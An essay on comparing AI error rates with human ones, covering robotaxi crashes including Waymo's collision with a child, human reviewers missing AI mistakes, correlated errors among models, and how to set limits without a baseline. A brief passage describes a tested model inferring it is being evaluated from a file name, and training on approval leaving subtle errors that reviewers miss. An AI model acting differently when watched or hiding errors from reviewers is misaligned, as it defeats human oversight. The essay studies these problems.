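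Public reaction is a more practical reason to look at each kind of failure. Koopman told Autonomous Vehicle International that Cruise had to shut down operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, although the company claimed its data showed a dramatic advantage over human drivers. A company that looks only at its total number of failures could lose all the benefit of its system because of one strange accident.

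However, judging each kind of injury separately can make any system look unacceptable. If an assessor compares 50 kinds, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm on each, a system no worse than people has a 92% chance of seeming worse on at least one. Someone also has to decide how finely to divide the injuries, and a critic can always divide them further.

The choice matters less if the company can prevent the new injuries while keeping the rest of the safety benefit. In the example, taking the whole fleet off the road for one unit of exposure would cause 75 extra injuries. If that were the only way to eliminate the new kind of injury, and doing so prevented five injuries per unit afterwards, it would take 15 units to make up for the pause. A narrow restriction would cause far fewer extra injuries. Koopman wanted Waymo to keep its cars away from school buses that were picking up or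 dropping off children, which would have affected only a small part of their driving. It seems better to use the total when deciding whether to use a system at all, and to look at each kind of injury separately when deciding where to restrict it and what to fix first.

### "Somebody will check it"

Many organisations plan to have people check an AI system's work, as they already check each other's. This plan assumes that reviewers catch most human errors, and that AI errors are similar enough for reviewers to catch most of those too. The first assumption is weak, since people inspecting spreadsheets found only 60% of the errors on average, but the second is a bigger problem.

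Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that our safeguards suit the ways people fail. Casinos rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task too long. People also tend to make several mistakes in a subject they know badly, and they often admit they don't know. A language model doesn't get tired, and it can state something absurd as confidently as something true, so a reviewer who watches for hesitation or fatigue will get no warning.

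Schneier and Sanders also wrote that AI errors don't cluster around particular topics. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Humanity's First Exam showed that this no longer describes the best models well.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think AI errors may be harder to catch even when they are easy to fix. They give the example of an AI agent that writes a test of whether another model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The other model could infer from the name that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer may not think to look for it.

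Bowkis and colleagues also argue that training an AI system on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others. Suppose a system makes 10 obvious and 10 subtle errors per 1,000 documents, and reviewers catch nine of the obvious ones and two of the subtle ones, so nine errors get through. Training then removes nine of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. The system now makes 11 errors instead of 20, but about eight still get through, and reviewers catch 26% of the errors, down from 55%. Bowkis and colleagues did not test this in an experiment, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

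Experiments show that people miss many AI errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the doctors missed two thirds of these on average. Only one doctor dealt with all four, yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

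Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

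People also have trouble checking AI agents. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 technology company employees use a web-browsing agent. The employees and the agent together got 16 of 31 completed tasks wrong. One person who tried to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order believed the agent's log, which listed three items, when only two were in the basket. The researchers then designed a clearer display and tested it on 12 people. With it, participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

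In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person supervised a team of AI agents in three experiments and caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors. Other agents may have caught some of the rest first, so the person might have found more working alone.

Reviewers could learn from their mistakes, but only if they find out about them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss difficult reasoning questions with either a chatbot that always argued for the right answer or one that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the wrong chatbot persuaded them 21% of the time and the right one 67%. Without this feedback, the wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%, and the researchers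 found no real difference between the two. A doctor who approves a draft reply and never hears what happened to the patient is in much the same position as the participants who got no feedback.

A study by Anthis and colleagues suggests that users don't necessarily treat an AI's ridiculous mistake as a sign that it will make other strange ones. In the study, 577 American adults watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams and then bid money for the chance to use it. The tool failed once, three times or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Failures on the simplest diagrams lowered it by only about a cent more than failures on the most complex, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bidding similar amounts in both cases may be sensible, since the number of failures was the same.

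These studies are strong evidence that human review lets many AI errors through, but much weaker evidence that it lets through more AI errors than human ones. The doctors in Biro's study reviewed no drafts by colleagues, and most of the errors in these studies were not especially strange. A better test would plant familiar and unfamiliar errors in documents by both people and AI systems, without telling reviewers who wrote each one. A difference in how often reviewers catch the two kinds of author's errors could matter a good deal. If staff and an AI system each make 10 errors per 1,000 documents, and reviewers catch 60% of the staff's errors but a third of the AI system's, four human errors and nearly seven AI errors will reach customers for every 1,000 documents each produces.

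### A thousand people and a thousand copies

Equal error rates can also hide a difference in timing. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of making a certain mistake on any given day, independently of each other. A company replaces them with 1,000 copies of one program, which all make the mistake on the same 0.1% of days. Both groups average one mistake a day.

| | 1,000 independent people | 1,000 copies of one program |
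|---|---|---|
| Average mistakes per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without a mistake | 37% | 99.9% |
| Days with five or more mistakes | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Typical worst day in 1,000 | 5 or 6 mistakes | 1,000 mistakes, if the program fails at all |

A hospital can probably cope with six wrong doses in a day, but not with 1,000. However, somebody would notice 1,000 wrong doses immediately, and one correction would fix every copy of the AI.

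Shared failure also makes a program's record misleading. After a year, there is a 69% chance that the copies have made no mistakes in 365,000 opportunities. The rule of three would then give an upper limit on the error rate of about 8 per million, although the true rate is 1,000 per million. The limit is wrong because 1,000 copies that always fail together provide only one independent observation a day.

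Real copies don't always fail together. If they work on different documents, they need a common trigger, such as a faulty update or, for robotaxis, a power cut. People aren't completely independent either, since a misleading instruction can cause a whole department to make the same mistake. But copies that get the same question do tend to give the same wrong answer. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same model. With the usual formula for effective sample size, ten such agents are worth

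10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 1.4

independent forecasters, and 1,000 would be worth only about 1.5.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested leading models as judges of other models' answers and found an error correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

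A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

Some of this agreement may have nothing to do with AI. People are also drawn to tempting wrong options, so two students who both miss a question will choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies and, for comparison, cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But the human range comes from other research, and cautious forecasts can raise the correlation by themselves, since two forecasters who answer "50%" to every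 question will have identical errors whatever they know.

Different models can still correct each other when their wrong answers differ. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) found that models from different companies never all gave the same wrong answer to any of 60 competition mathematics problems. They did so on 3% of graduate science questions and 14% of questions in a broad test of knowledge. With only 60 mathematics problems, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 5%, but agreement between models seems to be much better evidence of a correct answer in mathematics than in general knowledge.

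AI models may all miss the same kind of error. In Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), the best AI reviewer found 71 of 100 errors planted in psychology papers, and all the reviewers together found 93. The seven that none of them found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in AI systems that check medical notes. Given a flawed note and a correct version, the AI judges scored the flawed one lower 79% to 94% of the time if it contained added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% of the time if a fact was missing, when guessing would give 50%.

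The AI system did better when it listed the facts in the transcript and looked for each one in the note, but it still detected at most 37% of the notes with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro's team in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors. A hospital that already has one AI system checking its notes may therefore gain more from adding a doctor than a second AI system, even if the doctor misses more errors overall.

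## What standard can be used when no human rate can be found?

Regulators, hospitals and employers often have to approve or reject an AI system before anyone has measured how often people make the same mistake. They can compare the system with an imaginary person, judge it one situation at a time, set an error limit that isn't based on human performance, or use a range of possible human error rates.

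### An imaginary careful driver

Section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to write principles that will make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that this is already the legal standard for people. The government describes it as higher than the standard of the average driver. In its 2026 draft, the government groups the behaviours it expects from a careful and competent driver under five themes, including anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, according to *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*.

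To apply this standard, someone has to decide what a sober, attentive driver would do, but doesn't need to know how many miles such people drive. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, and that they also require a system to match or exceed a competent human driver. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the idea and does not presume that any method is better than another. A company therefore has some room to choose a reference driver its cars can easily beat. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) warns that a system may still be unsafe if the reference driver is not very competent.

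An older UN rule, Regulation 157, describes the careful driver in numbers. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway, and it requires them to prevent only the collisions that a skilled, attentive person could have prevented. It provides two computer models of a driver to help decide which collisions those are. In the first, the driver notices a car in the next lane once it has moved more than 0.375 metres from the middle of that lane, then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. If a collision is less than two seconds away by then, the driver brakes and reaches a deceleration of 7.6 metres per second squared after 0.6 seconds.

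Suppose the system's car is travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 miles an hour) and a car travelling at 20 starts to cut in front of it. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the model driver brakes and by another 9.5 metres before the two speeds match, so the model driver avoids a collision if the gap starts at more than 21 metres. A system that crashes after starting with a gap of 22 metres therefore fails, while one that started with 20 metres is excused. Adding a quarter of a second to the model driver's reaction time would raise the threshold to 23.5 metres, and the system would be excused in both cases.

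The regulation gives no source for these numbers. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) compared both models with real drivers in 38 near-crashes from SHRP 2, a large American study that filmed people driving. In each near-crash, another car cut in and the driver braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the event, removed the driver's braking and let each model brake instead. The first model generally reacted later than the real drivers and crashed in three events where they had not. The second usually braked much earlier than the drivers did, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements.

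Using only near-crashes favours the human drivers, because they all avoided a collision. But only three of the 685 events the researchers sampled from were crashes, so this probably doesn't explain why the first model crashed in three of 38. On this evidence, one of the regulation's two models of a "competent and careful" driver is worse than ordinary people who were watching the road, and the other is more cautious than nearly all of them. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) adds that the result also depends on how testers reduce real traffic to a few numbers for the simulation.

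Waymo uses a stricter model called NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver with their eyes on the conflict. Waymo fitted it to data on human drivers and uses it to decide whether new software is ready, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022). For each simulated emergency, the testers try braking, swerving left and swerving right, and take the best outcome as the benchmark. A real driver has to choose one without knowing how it will turn out, and no real driver watches the road all the time. Software that beats the model should therefore react better than people, provided the model is accurate, but software that does worse than the model could still react better than most people. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the model depend on expert judgement.

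Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, applied the model to reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software prevented a collision in 12 of 16 conflicts, and the model driver did so in 10. That difference is small, but the software also reduced the risk of serious injury more than the model driver did in every simulated event. Because all of these conflicts began with somebody else's mistake, the test measures how well a driver gets out of trouble but not how well a driver stays out of it.

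### Would a person have hit the child harder?

This limitation matters in a real collision that Waymo has judged with its model. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a Waymo with no one inside was travelling at 17 miles an hour near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing on the other side of the street and crossed quickly behind a large SUV into the Waymo's path. The Waymo braked but hit her. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

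Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the company's car slowed to under 6 miles an hour before hitting a child. According to Waymo's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour.

Nobody has a human rate for this situation, because no record shows how many children run out in front of attentive drivers going 17 miles an hour, or how fast the cars are going when they hit them. The model instead calculates what one imaginary driver would have done. If the Waymo and this driver both brake at 8 metres per second squared, the driver needs 1.2 metres to slow from 17 to 14 miles an hour, and the Waymo needs 3.2 metres to slow from 17 to 6. The Waymo must therefore have started braking about two metres earlier, a distance it covers in 0.26 seconds. Waymo's whole comparison depends on roughly a quarter of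 a second of reaction time, because an imaginary driver who reacted that much faster would have hit the child at the same speed as the Waymo.

A person's reaction time is hard to measure that precisely in real traffic. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that there is often no clear moment to "start the clock". A child who comes out from behind an SUV might first appear as a shadow under the bumper, then as a foot, then as a whole person. Someone has to decide which of these an attentive driver would have reacted to, and that choice could easily change the measured reaction time by a quarter of a second. The model's peer reviewers would not have checked that choice, because they read about the method before this collision happened.

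An attentive driver might also have approached more slowly. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the regulator said it would investigate whether the car had used "appropriate caution", given that children were arriving at the school. A crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were also nearby. If the imaginary driver starts at the Waymo's speed, as the phrase "in this same situation" suggests, a model of reactions can't show whether an attentive driver would have been going slower.

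The approach speed could matter more than the reaction time. Suppose the imaginary driver needs one second to start braking, which puts the car 8.8 metres from the child when she appears if the impact speed is to be 14 miles an hour. A driver with the same reactions who approached at other speeds would have done much better:

| Approach speed (miles an hour) | Impact speed (miles an hour) |
|---|---|
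| 17 | 14 |
| 15 | 8 |
| 14 or less | No impact |

This driver would have avoided the child by slowing down only 3 miles an hour, and so would have done better than the Waymo. The one second is an assumption, and a slower car would have reached the spot later, when the child might have been somewhere else. Waymo may well be right that its car reacted faster than a person would, but a careful person still might not have hit her.

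Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier, because a 15-mile-an-hour zone ended only about 40 feet before the point of impact, where the limit was 25. But the car could have stayed within both limits. It had just turned a corner after a stop sign, and gentle acceleration would have taken it from 15 to 17 miles an hour between the end of the zone and the start of braking. Its speed log would show whether it was speeding.

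To check Waymo's claim, an outsider would need that log, the video and sensor data from the first glimpse of the child, and the version of the model that Waymo used. Waymo would also have to disclose when it started the clock and what reaction time, braking strength and initial speed it assumed for the imaginary driver. A range of impact speeds would be more informative than a single figure, because attentive people don't all react equally fast. The Robot Report noted that the figure of 14 was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video. NHTSA has since asked Waymo for video starting at least 30 seconds before the contact and for every simulation and analysis of the event, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The NTSB has seen video from the car and a school camera, but had not determined the cause when it published its preliminary findings in March.

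### One situation at a time

Koopman wants a robotaxi compared with a careful and competent driver separately in every situation, and would keep it out of any situation where it does worse. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain. A company might include local roads but not motorways, or sunny days but not blizzards. Koopman wanted Waymo to exclude stopped school buses from the domain until it had solved the problem.

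The standard of a careful and competent driver works without a human rate when the rule is clear, such as stopping for a school bus. Such a driver stops, so the expected violation rate is practically zero, however often real drivers break the law. This is much stricter than comparing with the average motorist in Austin, and it seems fair when the driver only has to wait.

The standard is harder to apply when a careful driver might also fail. Under a similar test that Koopman proposed, legal liability would depend on whether a reasonable human driver would have avoided the crash. Chen and Shladover found it unclear how anyone could evaluate this. The answer would often come from a model like Waymo's, which would lead to the same disputes about reaction times and approach speeds.

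It is also unclear how narrow a situation should be. "Stopped school bus" seems reasonable, but "stopped school bus on a wet four-lane road at dawn" might occur only a few times a year, too rarely to tell a bad system from an unlucky one. Kusano and colleagues think it impractical to require software to beat the model driver in every variation of a scenario, so they judge it on groups of similar scenarios. But groups that are too broad can hide a weakness, just as an overall total can.

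A company can reduce the argument by deciding in advance when it will withdraw. Suppose it tolerates one violation per 10,000 stopped buses, meets 5,000 a month, and withdraws after three violations in a month. At the tolerated rate, it would withdraw unnecessarily in about 1.4% of months. If a faulty update made violations ten times as common, the company would have an 88% chance of withdrawing within the first month. Withdrawing after two violations would catch more faults but cause an unnecessary withdrawal in 9% of months.

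A car can withdraw only if it can detect that it is in the wrong situation, and software that fails to recognise a stopped school bus won't detect that it should stay away from one. Koopman therefore suggests using information from outside the car, such as the published times and places of school bus stops, or avoiding the hours when the buses run. No similar schedule exists for stop signs that appear on advertisements. The strangest AI errors may be the hardest to avoid in this way, because nobody has thought of the situation before the first failure.

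### A limit that doesn't mention people

An absolute limit applies to any kind of error, including unforeseen ones. Kusano and colleagues cite a draft international standard under which a developer may promise that hazardous behaviour will occur "less than once per x hours", though someone still has to choose x.

The best-known example is the aviation target of no more than one catastrophic failure of a given kind per billion flight hours. It makes no reference to human error, but it does come from experience. Regulators started with a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of those accidents to failures of the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, and divided the risk equally among them:

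1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Nobody can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one per billion hours by testing alone. By the rule of three, it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 computers running continuously. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected the shortcut of having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote.

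Suppose three versions each fail once in 55,000 hours. If their failures are independent, two of them will fail in the same hour, and outvote the third, about once in a billion hours. But if all three share a fault that appears once in 50 million hours, the system will fail about 20 times as often as the target allows. Testers would have to run it for 150 million hours without a failure to rule out a shared fault of that size. Separate teams can make the same mistakes, just as different language models do, so nobody can safely assume that the versions have no shared fault.

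Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked how much confidence a clean record provides. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at first, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is

t / (t + s)

If software has run for a year without failing, and there is no other reason to expect it to be reliable, it has only an even chance of getting through a second year and about a 1 in 114,000 chance of getting through a billion hours. Someone with a good reason to expect reliability could start from a more favourable prior, but Littlewood and Strigini did not think that evidence such as a careful development process or a good record with earlier products was strong enough to make up the difference.

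Aviation authorities ask for evidence of how developers specified, reviewed and tested software, rather than a measured failure rate. The requirements are stricter where a failure could bring down the aircraft. This approach is harder to apply to an AI model, because nobody wrote its behaviour line by line and reviewers can't check it against a specification in the same way.

An absolute limit can also be far too strict. The US rate of 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles is about one death per 2.8 million hours at 30 miles an hour. A regulator who copied the aviation limit for robotaxis would require them to be about 360 times safer than human drivers, and would reject a system that could halve road deaths.

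For office work, a limit based on cost is more realistic. If an invented decision in meeting minutes costs a company £5,000 on average, and the company is willing to lose 5p per set of minutes, it can accept one invented decision per 100,000 sets. Showing that an AI system meets this limit takes about 300,000 sets with no invented decisions, which is expensive but possible if software can do most of the checking.

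### Deciding with a range

Researchers who can't find a single human rate can often find a lower and an upper limit. The decision-maker can then check whether the choice would be the same at both limits. It also helps to decide in advance how much worse than people the AI system may be. Drug regulators do something similar in trials of a new drug that is cheaper or easier to take than the old one and needs only to be almost as effective.

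Suppose a company wants an AI system to write its minutes. Reviewers check 6,000 sets of minutes by staff and find no invented decisions, so the human rate is probably between 0 and 50 per 100,000. An invention usually costs this company about £500 to put right. Before testing any AI system, its managers decide to accept up to 20 more inventions per 100,000 than staff make, because £10,000 is less than they expect to save. The same reviewers then check 40,000 sets of minutes from each of three AI systems:

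| AI system | Inventions found | Likely rate per 100,000 | If staff make none (limit 20) | If staff make 50 per 100,000 (limit 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 to 16 | Accept | Accept |
| B | 16 | 25 to 61 | Reject | Accept |
| C | 60 | 120 to 186 | Reject | Reject |

The company can accept A and reject C without learning more about its staff. The human rate matters only for B, so only B would justify checking more of the staff's work. If the reviewers looked at about 60,000 sets of staff minutes and still found no inventions, the human rate would be at most 5 per 100,000 and the limit at most 25, just low enough to reject B. If they found that staff made more than 41 inventions per 100,000, the company could accept B.

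The managers had to set the margin as a difference, because a ratio doesn't work when the human rate could be zero. If it were zero, "no more than 1.5 times as many errors as people" would mean no errors at all, which no amount of testing could prove. Since A has to be acceptable even if staff never invent anything, the margin of 20 is in effect an absolute limit on its error rate.

If the managers had seen B's results first, they might have decided that a margin of 65 was reasonable, and B would have passed no matter what the human rate was. In San Francisco, four estimates of the human crash rate varied by a factor of four. Cruise's driverless cars would have met a 25% margin on two of them and failed on the other two, even before allowing for chance. Unless Cruise and its critics had agreed in advance on a margin and on which human rate to use, each side could pick the estimate that suited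 it.

The people who set the margin may not be the people the errors harm. A company can work out what a wrong set of minutes costs it, but a patient might not accept as many extra wrong doses for a shorter queue as the hospital would. The range can also be too wide to help. If reviewers had checked only 300 sets of staff minutes, the upper limit on the human rate would have been 1,000 per 100,000, and the company could not have rejected even C with confidence.

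### Explaining why there is no baseline

Whichever standard developers choose, they need to tell readers why they didn't use a human baseline. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for this explanation and an alternative comparison. It also asks developers to state which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered these conditions in advance. Registering them in advance keeps developers from changing the margin unnoticed after seeing the results.

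The standard draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers only chemistry and biology so far, though its creators think it would be fairly easy to extend to other subjects. They also say that it rates the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A developer could therefore meet the baseline requirement by writing that a human comparison was not feasible because people never make the error, and adding a weak alternative.

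For the company's minutes, a more useful entry would be: "We found no inventions in 6,000 sets of staff minutes, so the human rate could be anywhere from 0 to 50 per 100,000. We accepted the system because its rate is probably below 16 per 100,000, and we had set a limit of 20 before the test." A reader who thinks the limit should have been 10 could see that the system had not yet met it.
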